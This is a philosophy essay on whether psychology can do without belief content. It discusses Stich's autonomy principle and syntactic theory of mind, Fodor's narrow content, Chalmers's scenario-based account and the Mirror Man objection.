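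Burge restated his position in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), relying less heavily on Marr. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, nearly half of the book's 550 pages belong to the part that contains most of its discussion of the science. In an interview with Burge, Muñoz-Suárez describes the book's thesis about perception as a framework that, according to Burge, perceptual psychologists had assumed without stating it. If Burge is right, Stich's remark that he had yet to meet a psychologist who rejected the autonomy principle is weak evidence of how psychologists work, since people can reject a principle in practice without having considered it.

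### What evidence from psychology could show

An individualist would look for generalisations that psychologists lose if they classify duplicates differently. Egan describes an example from Brian Loar. Somebody finds a diary from either Earth or Twin Earth, with an entry that reads "No swimming today; the water is too rough." The reader can explain why the diarist stayed on the beach without knowing which planet she lived on. If psychologists had to explain diarists on Earth and Twin Earth differently, they would miss what the two cases have in common.

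An externalist would look for explanations that depend on what a mental state is about, the most promising of which concern accuracy and error. Psychologists who call an experience an illusion are comparing it with how things are, and they need some standard for what the experience represents. Burge claims that this standard comes from the things the perceiver normally deals with. An individualist would have to show either that psychologists can do without such a standard or that duplicates would always share it.

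Psychologists do not encounter the cases that would decide between them in the laboratory. Participants in experiments have grown up on the same planet, with the same liquid in the lakes and the same laws of optics. Putting someone in a virtual-reality headset doesn't help, because an externalist can say that the person's visual states still represent walls and doors after a lifetime of seeing real ones. Psychologists can therefore use ordinary descriptions of what people see and believe without deciding how they would describe a duplicate from elsewhere. Loar suggests that if duplicates became common, psychologists would probably develop more precise ways of picking out the states that duplicates share.

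Egan concludes that whether a psychological theory must ignore the environment depends on what the theory is for. A theory of the mechanisms behind an ability such as vision will probably treat duplicates alike. Social psychologists usually take such abilities for granted and ask how people behave in particular surroundings, so their theories probably will not. This view is more convincing than a single rule for all of psychology, and it limits what Stich can prove. The autonomy principle may be a good rule for explaining how Jones's brain gets him from hearing a number to leaping out of his chair, but it is much less obviously a good rule for explaining why people buy lottery tickets or telephone a lottery commission when they win.

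When Egan asked in another paper whether representational content has a role in scientific psychology, Stich called the question important and agreed with her that his later position on it was "less than clear".

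## Stich's proposal for a psychology without content

Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) proposes that psychologists should classify mental states by their causal and formal roles, and never by what they are about. He called this the syntactic theory of the mind. The theory is meant to give psychologists another way to explain Jones's dash to the phone if they may not explain it by his belief that he has won the lottery.

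Stich modeled his proposal on formal logic, in which a student can check the steps of a proof by comparing the shapes of the formulas, without knowing what any of them means. He thought psychologists could state the laws of thinking in much the same way.

### Formulas and brain states

Stich divides the theorist's job into three parts.

1. The theorist specifies a class of abstract formal objects, such as the formulas of a logical language, and gives each of them a structure.
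2. The theorist supposes that everyone the theory covers has brain states that help to cause behaviour, and that these states can be mapped to the formulas.
3. The theorist states laws about how the brain states cause one another, and picks out each state by its formula. The causal relations among the states then mirror formal relations among the formulas.

Suppose that a theorist maps one of Jones's brain states to "P → Q", where the arrow stands for "if ... then", and another to "P". Together they cause a third state, which the theorist maps to "Q". The law behind this is:

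For any formulas φ and ψ, if a person has belief-like states mapped to φ → ψ and to φ, then, other things being equal, the person will come to have one mapped to ψ.

We might read "P" as "my number has come up" and "Q" as "I must phone the lottery commission", but nothing in the law concerns lotteries. To apply it, we need only check that the second formula matches the part of the first before the arrow. The same law covers a man whose "P" we would read as "it is raining" and whose "Q" we would read as "I should take my umbrella". The word "belief-like" marks only a kind of causal role, different from that of "desire-like" states, so it doesn't reintroduce content either.

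The folk-psychological version of the law is that people who believe a conditional and its "if" part tend to infer its "then" part. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, points out that even this version depends only on the form of the beliefs. Psychologists would therefore lose little by giving up content when they explain inference.

The mapping need not be the same for everyone. Two people can have quite different neural states that both go with "P", so long as the states play the same role. Aydede makes the idea more precise by writing the whole theory as one long sentence:

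T[s₁, s₂, …, B(δ₁), B(δ₂), …, D(δ₁), D(δ₂), …, b₁, b₂, …]

Here the s's are types of stimulation, the b's are types of behaviour and the δ's are formulas. B is a function that takes each formula to the belief-like brain states that go with it, and D does the same for desire-like states. The next step is to replace B and D with variables:

∃f₁ ∃f₂ T[s₁, s₂, …, f₁(δ₁), f₁(δ₂), …, f₂(δ₁), f₂(δ₂), …, b₁, b₂, …]

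This second sentence is true if at least one pair of functions from formulas to brain states makes all the laws true. If exactly one pair does, B is the first function in that pair and D is the second. A brain state therefore corresponds to "P" because it has the causal role that the theory assigns to "P", and the formula is just a label for that role. Aydede concludes that the theory does not require anything like sentences in the brain. Stich had already said this, though he found it almost impossible not to talk as if there were some.

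### Skinny and fat syntax

A symbol's shape does not settle its syntax, although the word "syntactic" can suggest that a scientist might read off a brain state's formula by looking closely at the state. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, gives an English example: "Flying planes can be dangerous" has one shape but two grammatical structures. Devitt therefore distinguishes *formal* properties, such as an inscription's shape or a pattern of switches in a computer, from *syntactic* properties, which a symbol has because of its relations to other symbols in the system.

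Stich accepts that a brain state is an "if ... then" state because it tends to produce a state mapped to "Q" when a state mapped to "P" is also present, and that no brain state is one when considered on its own.

Devitt also noticed that the 1983 book was unclear about which causal relations determine a state's syntactic type. On one standard, two states are of the same type if they interact with other mental states in much the same way. On a stricter standard, they must also have much the same causal links with stimuli and behaviour. Stich called the first *skinny* syntax and the second *fat* syntax, and said he had always meant the fat kind.

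Two zoo visitors might reason in exactly the same way, one about echidnas and the other about platypuses. Each might conclude, for example, that the animal lays eggs and must be a strange sort of mammal. Their states could have the same skinny syntax but would differ in fat syntax, because the sight of spines triggers one visitor's state and the sight of a bill triggers the other's.

Duplicates share both kinds of syntax. They share skinny syntax because their brains are identical, so their mental states interact in the same ways. Fat syntax adds relations to stimuli, but these stimuli are patterns of stimulation at the sense organs, not lakes or animals. The same pattern of light reaching the eyes would have the same effects in Oscar and his duplicate, whether it came from H2O or XYZ. Fat syntax is therefore relational and still satisfies the autonomy principle.

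Devitt doubts that fat syntax is syntax. He divides mental processes into those that lead from the senses to thoughts, from thoughts to other thoughts, and from thoughts to behaviour. He argues that syntax is enough for laws about inference, but that philosophers have tended to treat inference as if it were the whole of thinking. No set of relations among thoughts can explain why the sight of an echidna leads to one thought and not another. Fat syntax includes the links to the senses and behaviour, but according to Aydede, Devitt holds that classifying thoughts by these links means classifying them by a kind of meaning.

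This dispute is partly about the word "syntax", but it affects how radical Stich's proposal is. Devitt says that a psychology limited to syntax in the strict sense would break sharply with folk psychology, whereas one that also used his kind of meaning might not. Crane goes further and argues that a language of thought cannot have syntax without semantics. In his view, no position is available between content-based psychology and the view of the Churchlands, who reject both the language of thought and folk psychology.

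### What the theory can do with Mrs T.

Stich's main argument for the theory is that its laws would cover people whose beliefs are hard to describe. He imagines telling Mrs T., shortly before her death, "If McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio". She replies, "Well, then, he is buried in Ohio." Her reply looks like an ordinary inference, but if she no longer believes that McKinley was assassinated, a law about people who believe a conditional and its "if" part does not apply to her. The syntactic law applies regardless of what else she has forgotten.

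Stich expected similar benefits in the study of children, clinical patients and animals. The theory would also help with people whose words have such a complicated history that nobody can say what they refer to. A psychologist could map these people's mental states to formulas without knowing what the words refer to.

For people who reason in unusual ways, the psychologist would have to write new laws using new formulas, and Aydede notes that those formulas would not be comparable with ours. Stich's theory might therefore let psychologists describe every mind, but not with one set of laws.

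Aydede's main objection is that the theory does no better than folk psychology even in the case of Mrs T. The laws about inference that Stich discusses all depend on logical form, so they apply in the same way to "McKinley was assassinated" and "McKinley was bald". A brain state is supposed to get its formula from its place in the laws, so if the laws give these two formulas the same place, nothing determines which of them goes with a given state. Stich needs very fine distinctions, because on his view even "Tully was bald" and "Cicero was bald" are different syntactic types, although Tully and Cicero were the same man.

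To tell such states apart, a theorist needs laws about particular formulas. One might be that a state mapped to "x is a cow" tends to produce a state mapped to "x is an animal". For Mrs T., the relevant law would presumably be that a state mapped to "x was assassinated" tends to produce one mapped to "x is dead", a transition she no longer makes. If a state has to support that transition to count as an "assassinated" state, hers no longer is one, just as folk psychology implies.

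Stich could reply that the transition depended on a separate belief that people who have been assassinated are dead, and that Mrs T. has only forgotten that belief. But then the transition is just another case of the general law about conditionals, so it can't help determine which formula her state corresponds to.

Links to stimuli and behaviour might help instead. Aydede thinks they could identify at most a small group of states close to observation. Mrs T.'s state is also linked to her saying "McKinley was assassinated", but a French speaker's state would not be. The objection is serious because Mrs T.'s case was supposed to show the advantage of the syntactic theory most clearly.

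Aydede also argues that psychologists could not begin to build a syntactic theory without talking about content. It is hard to see how anyone would guess which formula to give one of Jones's states without first asking what he thinks. Aydede recognises that this argument concerns how people discover a theory, not what the finished theory contains.

### The hotel fire

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the opposite complaint, that syntactic laws would miss generalisations that content-based laws capture. In a hotel fire, one guest might smell smoke, another might hear the alarm, and a third, who is deaf, might see a flashing light. One of them runs down the stairs, one climbs out of a window, and one leaves by a ramp in a wheelchair. Neither the stimuli nor the movements have much in common physically, but the guests all share the belief that the hotel is on fire and the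 desire to get out.

This is a good reason not to describe people only in terms of physics or muscle movements, but the syntactic theory does not do that. A theorist could map a state of each guest to the same formula, "F", and propose a law about what people with an F-state do. The law could even mention leaving the hotel, because any guest's duplicate would also leave.

Fodor had a stronger version of the objection. In an unpublished paper that Devitt quotes, he says that mental states covered by a single psychological law may differ considerably in syntax, because different computations can have similar effects. If that is true of the guests, their states might correspond to three different formulas. The psychologist would then have three laws and no explanation of why all three guests left. Egan (1989) argues similarly that content-based theories readily explain a large class of behavioural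 regularities that syntactic theories seem unable to explain. She also denies that syntactic theories capture any psychological generalisations that content-based theories cannot.

Stich's answer, in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, starts from a premise Fodor accepts, that the mind is a machine whose workings depend only on syntax. If so, states that differ in syntax will interact differently even when they have the same content. Suppose a sharp reasoner and a poor one both believe that if the alarm is ringing, there is a fire. When they learn that there is no fire, the sharp reasoner concludes that the alarm isn't ringing, and the poor one concludes nothing. A law about everyone with that belief will be wrong about one of them, or too loose to predict what either will do. Stich therefore holds that the precise laws are syntactic, because laws based on content group together people who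 think differently.

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor had already responded to the 1983 book by saying that Stich had confused laws with the mechanisms behind them. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, even though the mechanism is genetic and can be described without mentioning tallness. In the same way, psychological laws can be about content while the mechanisms behind them are syntactic.

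Devitt warns that this kind of reply is too easy, since it would let anyone save a discredited folk theory by moving it to "a different level". He requires that the higher-level theory explain something the lower-level one does not, and that its properties depend on the lower-level properties in some plausible way. He thinks Fodor's position fails both requirements. But the hotel fire seems to meet the first, because an explanation that cited only three separate mechanisms would make it look like a coincidence that everyone left. Stich has given a good reason to expect laws about content to be rough, but he has not shown that psychologists can do without them.

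In a later paper, Egan argued that content has another use. The laws of a computational theory don't mention it, but psychologists need it to explain why a computation counts as the exercise of some ability. For instance, a description of how a machine turns some marks into others doesn't explain how it adds unless it includes which marks stand for which numbers. Stich replied that this may not be the kind of content folk psychology uses. On Egan's account, the content of a visual state depends on which features of the surroundings it tracks, so Mrs T.'s visual states would have kept their content no matter how much she forgot.

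Stich softened his 1983 position over time. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he wrote that it was still undecided whether a successful science could use content. He later said that he had "rather naïvely assumed" that all serious psychology would eventually become computational, and that this had clearly not happened. He also doubted that his syntactic account would fit connectionist models, which explain thinking by the activity of networks of simple units.

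### How alike two states must be

Fat syntax may also divide people too finely. If a trusted friend told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it, and so would Stich. But many sights and sounds would also give Stich that belief, and they would have no effect on Keller. Their states therefore differ in fat syntax, although both believe the same thing. Colour blindness produces smaller differences of the same kind.

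Stich uses the example to argue that content, even narrow content, is too coarse for a computational psychology. But the example can equally support the conclusion that fat syntax is too fine. Hardly any two people have exactly the same eyesight, hearing and habits of inference. If the patterns had to match exactly, perhaps only duplicates would share a state, and no law about such states would cover two ordinary people.

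Stich requires only that the patterns be "pretty much the same". That avoids the absurd result, but someone must then decide how much difference to allow. A psychologist who studies inference could ignore Keller's blindness, but one who studies perception could not. Whether Keller and Stich share a state would then depend on the purpose of the inquiry, as Stich had said of belief. According to Aydede, Stich seems to have thought that a state corresponds to a formula if it obeys a substantial number of the relevant laws, and Stich admitted that this leaves some vagueness.

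Fat syntax still has an advantage over ordinary belief attribution. Psychologists who use it compare only causal patterns, so they don't have to weigh those patterns against reference and surrounding beliefs, or use their own minds as the standard.

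## Narrow content as a way to keep belief in science

Fodor agreed with Stich that psychology may use only what duplicates share, and that duplicates can differ in what they believe. But he tried to keep content in psychology by proposing, in *Psychosemantics*, that beliefs also have narrow content, which duplicates do share. If he was right, psychologists could still explain Jones's dash to the phone by what Jones believes, as long as they identified the belief by its narrow content.

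### An inner belief plus a relation

Stich had considered an early form of this reply in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*. A critic who objects that all his examples are *de re* beliefs can add that such beliefs are hybrids, like knowledge. On this view, believing something about Saul Kripke means having an inner belief and standing in some relation to Kripke. The duplicate on the distant planet has the same inner belief but stands in that relation to a different man. Psychologists can use the inner belief and ignore the relation.

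Stich agreed that what people believe about Kripke depends both on the state of their heads and on their relations to the world, so there must be some account, however complicated, of how the two combine. But he denied that the part inside the head would be a belief, since by itself it would have no truth value and refer to nothing.

This conclusion is a little hasty. Until somebody uses the sentence "I am hungry", it is neither true nor false, and the word "I" refers to nobody. The sentence still has a meaning that every English speaker knows, and that meaning determines who has to be hungry for it to be true on a given occasion. The inner part of a belief about Kripke might have the same sort of meaning.

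### Fodor's function from contexts to contents

Fodor's proposal makes this idea exact. A function, in the mathematical sense, assigns one output to each input. Fodor takes the narrow content of a belief to be a function from contexts to wide contents. For a belief *b* and a context *c*:

N_b(*c*) = the wide content that *b* would have in *c*

Two beliefs have the same narrow content if their functions give the same output for every context. The context has to include the place where the thinker acquired the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Oscar were suddenly moved to Twin Earth, his thoughts would still be about water, at least at first, and he would probably mistake XYZ for it. Fodor said that the context "anchors" a thought, but admitted that this term was not very well defined.

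For the state that leads Oscar and his duplicate to say "water is wet", the function looks like this:

| | If the thinker's context is Earth | If the thinker's context is Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar's state | that H2O is wet | that XYZ is wet |
| His duplicate's state | that H2O is wet | that XYZ is wet |

Oscar is on Earth and his duplicate is on Twin Earth, so their beliefs differ in wide content. But the two rows are the same, so the beliefs have the same narrow content. Fodor thought that, short of a miracle, the narrow content had to be the same because the two men's brains are identical.

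Fodor also said that to keep beliefs, a science must posit states that have causal powers, can be evaluated as true or false, and largely conform to the generalisations of folk psychology. He wavered over whether narrow content met the second requirement. In one passage he wrote that only wide contents have "conditions of satisfaction", which concedes Stich's point of 1978. In another he said that a narrow content can be evaluated relative to a context. Stich did not press the point in his 1991 reply, because he thought narrow content had a worse problem.

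### Saying what the duplicates both think

Many philosophers objected that nobody can say what a narrow content is. Oscar and his duplicate are supposed to share a thought, but it can't be that water is wet, since the duplicate doesn't think that, or that XYZ is wet, since Oscar doesn't. A psychologist who can't say what both men think will have trouble stating laws about it.

One could try to state a belief's narrow content with a description, such as "the clear, colourless liquid that fills the lakes around here is wet", but words like "liquid" and "lake" may themselves have wide content. Replacing each of them with a further description may not solve the problem, because there may not be enough words with purely narrow content.

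Fodor replied that we can't express the content but can "sneak up on" it by mentioning the English sentence "Water is wet". Stich thought Fodor was conceding too much, and offered him a better answer. He put the content in square brackets and defined a new kind of belief attribution:

A person *believes that [p]* if and only if that person believes that p or is a duplicate of someone who believes that p.

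Oscar and his duplicate both believe that [water is wet]. With this notation, a psychologist could state a law about anyone who wants [water] and believes that [the tap will supply water], and the law would apply to people on both planets.

Stich illustrates an odd consequence of the device by moving Putnam's two metals to the south and north of a single country. Southern Sam, who knows little about metals, believes that pots are typically made of aluminium. His duplicate, Northern Sam, uses the same words to express the belief that they are made of molybdenum. Since they are duplicates, each of them believes both that [pots are typically made of aluminium] and that [pots are typically made of molybdenum].

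Stich found nothing surprising in this, but one of his own footnotes suggests a further problem. Suppose a northern expert can tell the two metals apart by sight and touch. A duplicate of the expert living in the south would see that the local pots were not made of the metal he expected. So probably no duplicate of the expert believes that pots are made of aluminium, and the expert has only the bracketed belief about molybdenum. A southern expert would presumably have only the one about aluminium. Each Sam then shares one bracketed belief with the northern expert and the other with the southern expert, although the experts share neither with each other. One would expect sameness of content to work like sameness of weight, where two things that each weigh the same as a third must weigh the same as each other.

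The brackets also group together people who think very differently. Anyone who believes that water is wet believes that [water is wet], whether they are an expert chemist or know only that it comes out of the tap. This matters in cases like Kripke's story of Pierre, who grows up in France believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English from people there, and comes to believe that London is not pretty, without realising that London is Londres. His two beliefs contradict each other in wide content, but he hasn't reasoned badly. Many philosophers wanted narrow content partly to explain how Pierre could be rational, but in Stich's notation he just believes that [London is pretty] and that [London is not pretty].

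Fodor's function does separate the chemist from Oscar. If the chemist had spent his life on Twin Earth in the same internal state, he would still have thought of water as H2O, so his belief would not have been about XYZ. So although Stich's brackets let psychologists talk about what duplicates share, they do not always reproduce the distinctions that Fodor's functions make.

### Helen Keller and the fat cat

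Stich's main objection is that narrow content sorts beliefs too coarsely for the psychology Fodor wanted. Each category of narrow content includes everyone who has a certain belief, plus their duplicates, so it is larger than the category of people who have that belief. Fat syntax, Stich's own way of sorting mental states by their causal patterns, also puts duplicates together, so one might expect it to produce the same groups as narrow content.

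Narrow content and fat syntax don't classify mental states in the same way. Helen Keller and Stich can both believe that [there is a fat cat in the room], although their states differ in fat syntax. Since Fodor agrees that the workings of the mind depend only on syntax, Stich concluded that many accurate generalisations about the mind can't be stated in terms of narrow content.

The word "many" in this conclusion leaves Fodor a possible reply. To predict what will make someone believe there is a cat in the room, a psychologist has to know whether that person can see. But if Keller and Stich both had this belief and were both allergic to cats, they would both leave the room, and a law about what people with that belief and that allergy do would cover them both. Fodor required only that the generalisations of folk psychology be largely true, and most of them concern what people do with their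 beliefs once they have them. Stich's examples of good and bad reasoners are more of a threat, since they concern what happens after a person has acquired a belief.

The philosopher Kenneth Taylor objected that Stich was attacking his own brackets instead of Fodor's functions. Keller and Stich have beliefs with the same wide content here, but their beliefs might differ in wide content in other contexts. Suppose the animals that felt like cats were not the ones that looked and sounded like cats. Keller's thought would presumably be about the first kind of animal, while Stich's might be about the second. If so, their functions differ, and so do their narrow contents.

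Stich answered that he did not understand what it would be to put himself in Keller's context, including whether he would need her disabilities or her whole biography. He also saw no reason to think that functions sort people the same way fat syntax does, and Fodor had given none. Finally, if Keller's function differs from his, the functions of people much more like him may differ too, and perhaps only duplicates would share a narrow content.

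The last answer is the most damaging, because Fodor must then choose between categories that are too large and ones that are too small. One way out would be to compare people's functions only over a limited range of contexts, such as those they are likely to encounter. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly suggests that narrowness may be a matter of degree and depend on which possibilities one considers. But somebody has to choose the range, and the choice will depend on what they want to explain. Stich's own fat syntax has the same difficulty. Aydede argues more generally that the syntactic theory has exactly the same structure as a theory that defines narrow content by causal role, so the faults Stich finds in content also affect his own theory.

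Stich also argued that narrow content is no more stable than the belief attributions it comes from. Whether Mrs T. believes that McKinley was assassinated depends, he thinks, on who is asking and why. If so, whether she believes that [McKinley was assassinated] depends on the same things, because the brackets extend the original description to her duplicates without making it any more exact. He concluded that Fodor had met only one of three requirements, the one about causal powers. This objection depends on Stich's account of ordinary attribution being right, and psychologists could answer it by agreeing on a standard for attribution. It also applies only to narrow content constructed from ordinary content.

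### Scenarios that a thought leaves open

Building narrow content out of wide content causes other problems. We might try to give Oscar's belief a truth value in each context by finding the wide content it would have there and checking whether that content would be true. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker asked what has to stay the same across contexts for it to count as the same belief. If only the mental "sentence" has to stay the same, it will mean that dogs have fur in some contexts. If the wide content has to stay the same, Twin Earth is excluded, because the belief would have a different wide content there. If the narrow content has to stay the same, we must already know what the narrow content is.

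In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers starts instead from the thinker's point of view. The first of his six puzzles about the contents of thought is whether content is in the head. He calls a thought *epistemically possible* if nobody could rule it out *a priori*, meaning by reasoning without appeal to experience. A *scenario* is a way the world could be, for all anyone can tell *a priori*, with every detail included. It also specifies which person is the thinker and what time it is.

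A thought *endorses* a scenario if someone who accepted that the scenario was actual should also accept the thought. The narrow content of a thought is the set of scenarios it endorses. If the sentence S expresses the thought T, and D is a complete description of the scenario W, then:

W belongs to the narrow content of T if and only if "if D, then S" is knowable *a priori*.

Suppose Oscar thinks that the lakes contain water, and consider two scenarios that are alike except for the chemistry of the liquid in the lakes around him. If he learned that it was H2O, he should conclude that the lakes contained water. If he learned that it was XYZ, he should still conclude that they contained water, and that water was XYZ. Both scenarios therefore belong to the narrow content of his thought. Other thoughts distinguish them:

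| Thought | The liquid in the lakes is H2O | The liquid in the lakes is XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| The lakes contain water | included | included |
| Water is H2O | included | excluded |
| Water is XYZ | excluded | included |

Chalmers reconciles this with Putnam's claim that XYZ is not water by separating two questions. The first is "If the lakes do contain XYZ, is it water?" Here we suppose that our own lakes have always contained XYZ, and the answer is yes. The second is "If the lakes had contained XYZ, would it have been water?" Here we take for granted that the lakes actually contain H2O, and on Putnam's view the answer is no. Narrow content depends on the first question, and wide content on the second.

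The account gives Stich what he said was missing in 1978. The ancestor in his example and the ancestor's duplicate each have a belief they would express as "lizards dissolve in water". The narrow content of each belief is the set of scenarios in which the watery liquid around the thinker dissolves lizards. The duplicate's situation is in this set and the ancestor's is not, so the duplicate's belief is true and the ancestor's is false. Narrow content of this kind represents the world as being a certain way from the thinker's position, and whether the thinker is right depends on what that position is actually like.

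Lewis had treated beliefs about oneself in much the same way, and Chalmers says his framework has a good deal in common with Lewis's. But Chalmers can deal with the two Kripkes, who were a problem for Lewis, without rewriting the belief that Kripke was born in Nebraska. On his account, the belief has a wide content, which concerns Kripke himself, and a narrow content, which the duplicates share. The account also helps with Pierre, who can consistently suppose that there are two cities, one pretty and the other not. Some scenarios fit both of his beliefs, so they don't conflict in narrow content.

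The description of a scenario must not contain words like "water", since that would decide the matter in advance, so Chalmers excludes most names, words for natural kinds, and words whose meaning the thinker leaves to experts. Critics doubt that enough words remain to describe a whole world. It is also unclear how the account applies to animals. Fido may well believe something about the squirrel, but he can't work out whether he should still believe it if squirrels turned out to be machines. Stich wanted a psychology that would cover dogs, small children and Mrs T., and an account based on what a thinker could work out *a priori* suits them badly.

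Even for adults, the account may still face the objection that narrow content sorts people too finely. Oscar and the chemist have different narrow contents, because the chemist's thought that the lakes contain water excludes the scenario in which they contain XYZ. That result seems right, but hardly any two people would draw the same conclusions about every possible scenario, so psychologists would again have to say how much difference to ignore.

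### Mirror Man

In *Reply to Speaks* (2021), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne remark that Chalmers's programme is widely regarded as the best hope for narrow content. They had argued in *Narrow content* (2018) that this hope was "forlorn". They accept that one can assign narrow contents to thoughts. In their *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they point out that one could assign the same content to every thought there has ever been. Duplicates would then share all their contents, but nobody would have learned anything about them. They ask whether any narrow content is useful.

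They begin with the modest condition that a thought's content and the circumstances in which the thought occurs should together determine whether it is true. It is difficult to say what the circumstances include. They argue through a series of cases.

1. Perhaps the circumstances are just the possible world in which the thought occurs. But suppose that Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices in the same world, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Varnsen is right, and his duplicate, who is in room 251, is wrong.
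2. Perhaps they also include who the thinker is. But Loop Lady's inner life repeats itself endlessly, so she has thoughts that are exactly alike on the inside at different times, and some are true while others are false.
3. Perhaps they also include the time. But Mirror Man's brain is perfectly symmetrical, and he has two matching thoughts at once, each of which he would express as "That is human". One is about a person on one side of him, and the other is about a wax figure on the other side.

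Stich had already raised the first two difficulties with his examples of Jones and Smith, who each hope to win the same election, and of the man in the freezer. Chalmers's scenarios deal with both difficulties because they specify a thinker and a time. But Mirror Man has two thoughts that are alike in every internal respect, so they must have the same narrow content. One is true and the other false, even though they have the same thinker, time and world.

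One could add the individual thought to the circumstances. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that this makes the condition too easy to meet, because we could again give every thought the same content and explain every difference in truth by the circumstances alone.

They also argue that narrow content cannot explain which thoughts a person can connect *a priori*. When Mirror Man thinks "if that is human, then that is human", he can't be wrong if he means the same figure both times, but he can be if he means one figure and then the other. The two cases must have the same narrow content, because his thoughts about the two figures match.

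Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a "formidable stumbling-block" for anyone who holds that all content is in the head. Some replies dispute the case itself. Chalmers and Jerzak suggest that a thing and its mirror image are not exactly alike, and Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that the two halves of Mirror Man's brain are in effect two thinkers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, *Narrow Content* has further examples that neither reply can handle.

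Another reply is to assign content to a whole person at a time rather than to individual thoughts. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, favours a more traditional framework of this kind, although he thinks it strengthens the case against narrow content. In *Reply to Byrne* (2021), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded that some of their objections to this approach were not decisive, and that on one version of it Mirror Man would pose no threat. They still maintained that a framework based on individual thoughts better suits what defenders of narrow content usually want. That seems true of psychologists who want to explain Jones's dash by one belief rather than by his entire view of the world.

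Chalmers also proposes relaxing the definition so that content could depend on which particular thinker or thought is involved, as well as on what they are like, but not on the environment. Exact duplicates could then differ in some of their contents, but he thinks the view would still be "internalist enough to be interesting". Bourget and Mendelovici (2022), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, agree that the dispute was always about whether anything outside the thinker determines content. This may be a good defence of the idea that content is in the head, but it is less useful against Stich, because his autonomy principle allows psychologists to use only what duplicates share.

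Sarah Sawyer objects, in *The nature of content*, that the book relies on examples involving words such as "I", and that these examples reveal nothing very interesting about mental states. One could also give up the condition about truth, but in *Reply to Pietroski* Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that Mirror Man is a problem even for a theory that no longer requires content to settle what a thought applies to.

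Mirror Man is a weaker objection to narrow content when it is used to explain behaviour, as Fodor intended. Suppose that Mirror Man wants to shake hands with every human being he meets. He will hold out both hands, and his thought about the wax figure will move one arm exactly as his thought about the person moves the other. A psychologist can explain these movements just as well by giving the two thoughts the same content. The contents would have to differ only if the psychologist also wanted to explain why one handshake succeeds and the other fails. The book discusses the explanation of behaviour only briefly, but it does show how hard it is to find a content that duplicates always share and that also determines whether a thought is true. Stich's doubt in 1978 about calling the shared state a belief was of the same kind.

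### Fodor changes his mind

Fodor had stopped defending narrow content long before Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne wrote. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he gave up the idea that it was important for psychology. As Aydede explains, Fodor asks in the book how psychological laws can be about content if thinking is computation. In 1987 he had taken Twin Earth to show that wide content could not appear in such laws, because two people could be in the same computational state but think about different things. He now argued that a computational mechanism can implement laws about wide content if computational states and wide contents match reliably enough in the actual world, even if they don't match in every possible case.

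He therefore had to explain away the cases in which they fail to match. He thought psychologists could ignore Twin Earth, because a science has to be true only of what the laws of nature permit. There is no such planet, he argued, and no reason to think that the laws of chemistry allow one.

Elms and beeches raise a more ordinary problem, since many people have the same vague idea of both trees. Fodor pointed out that such people can ask an expert, much as a chemist uses litmus paper to tell acids from bases. Someone who really wants an elm will end up with an elm, so wanting an elm leads to different behavior from wanting a beech.

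That leaves people like Oedipus, who think of one person in two ways without realising that it is the same person. Fodor agreed that such people exist and that laws about wide content give the wrong predictions about them. It is more or less a law that men try not to marry their mothers, but Oedipus married his. However, people usually find out the facts their plans depend on, since otherwise their plans would seldom work. Fodor concluded that cases like Oedipus's are accidents, and that a law which holds only when other things are equal can have such exceptions.

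This position rejects the autonomy principle, which Fodor had defended in various forms for more than a decade. The principle covers every possible duplicate, and Fodor now held that far-fetched ones don't matter. His argument works quite well for John and Robin, who each refuse a salad with the words "chicory is bitter". If each man sent out for some chicory, an American greengrocer would give John the curly vegetable and an English one would give Robin the smooth one, so the difference in their beliefs would affect what they got. The argument works less well for Pierre, who may live in London for years without discovering his mistake. It also doesn't answer Stich's complaint that belief attributions vary with the purposes of whoever makes them, because the laws Fodor now wanted are about the same wide content that those attributions report.

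## Does folk psychology fail if science does not use it?

If Stich is right about the science, psychologists will one day explain Jones's dash to the phone without mentioning what he believes. The last step of the autonomy argument is to conclude from this that folk psychology is false, or that Jones has no beliefs at all. Stich and Ravenscroft describe what would follow if there were no beliefs or desires. Historians ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. Neither answer could be right if he had no beliefs or desires. Philosophers who ask which beliefs are justified would have no subject matter, and therapists could not help anyone by removing irrational beliefs.

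### Beliefs and sunburn

It is easy to run three claims together here:

- A mature science of behaviour will not use the concept of belief.
- Folk psychology is largely false.
- There are no beliefs.

The argument from duplicates supports only the claim about science, and only for beliefs that one duplicate can have and another lack. Stich accepts that it does not follow from this claim that folk psychology is far from the truth or that there are no beliefs.

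Sunburn shows that a category can apply to people and explain what happens to them even if science does not use it. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Someone who falls asleep under a sunlamp may end up with skin exactly like a sunburnt holidaymaker's, but doesn't have a sunburn. A physiologist who studies how burnt skin swells and heals can ignore the difference, because both people's skin will behave the same way. But people still get sunburnt, and a sunburn can still keep somebody awake. If beliefs are like this, Jones can believe that he has won, and that belief can make him go to the phone, even if scientists studying what happens in his head treat him and his duplicate alike.

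To show that folk psychology is false, Stich would need to find a folk-psychological claim about beliefs that the science contradicts. The belief-desire thesis, which holds that there are scientific laws about beliefs, is a philosopher's thesis about folk psychology and not one of its claims. Someone who explains why Jones ran to the phone need not have any opinion about scientific laws.

The duplicates do not refute the everyday generalisations either. Oscar wants water, believes the tap will supply it, and turns on the tap. His duplicate wants XYZ, believes the tap will supply that, and also turns on the tap. Both men act as folk psychology would lead us to expect, although they want and believe different things.

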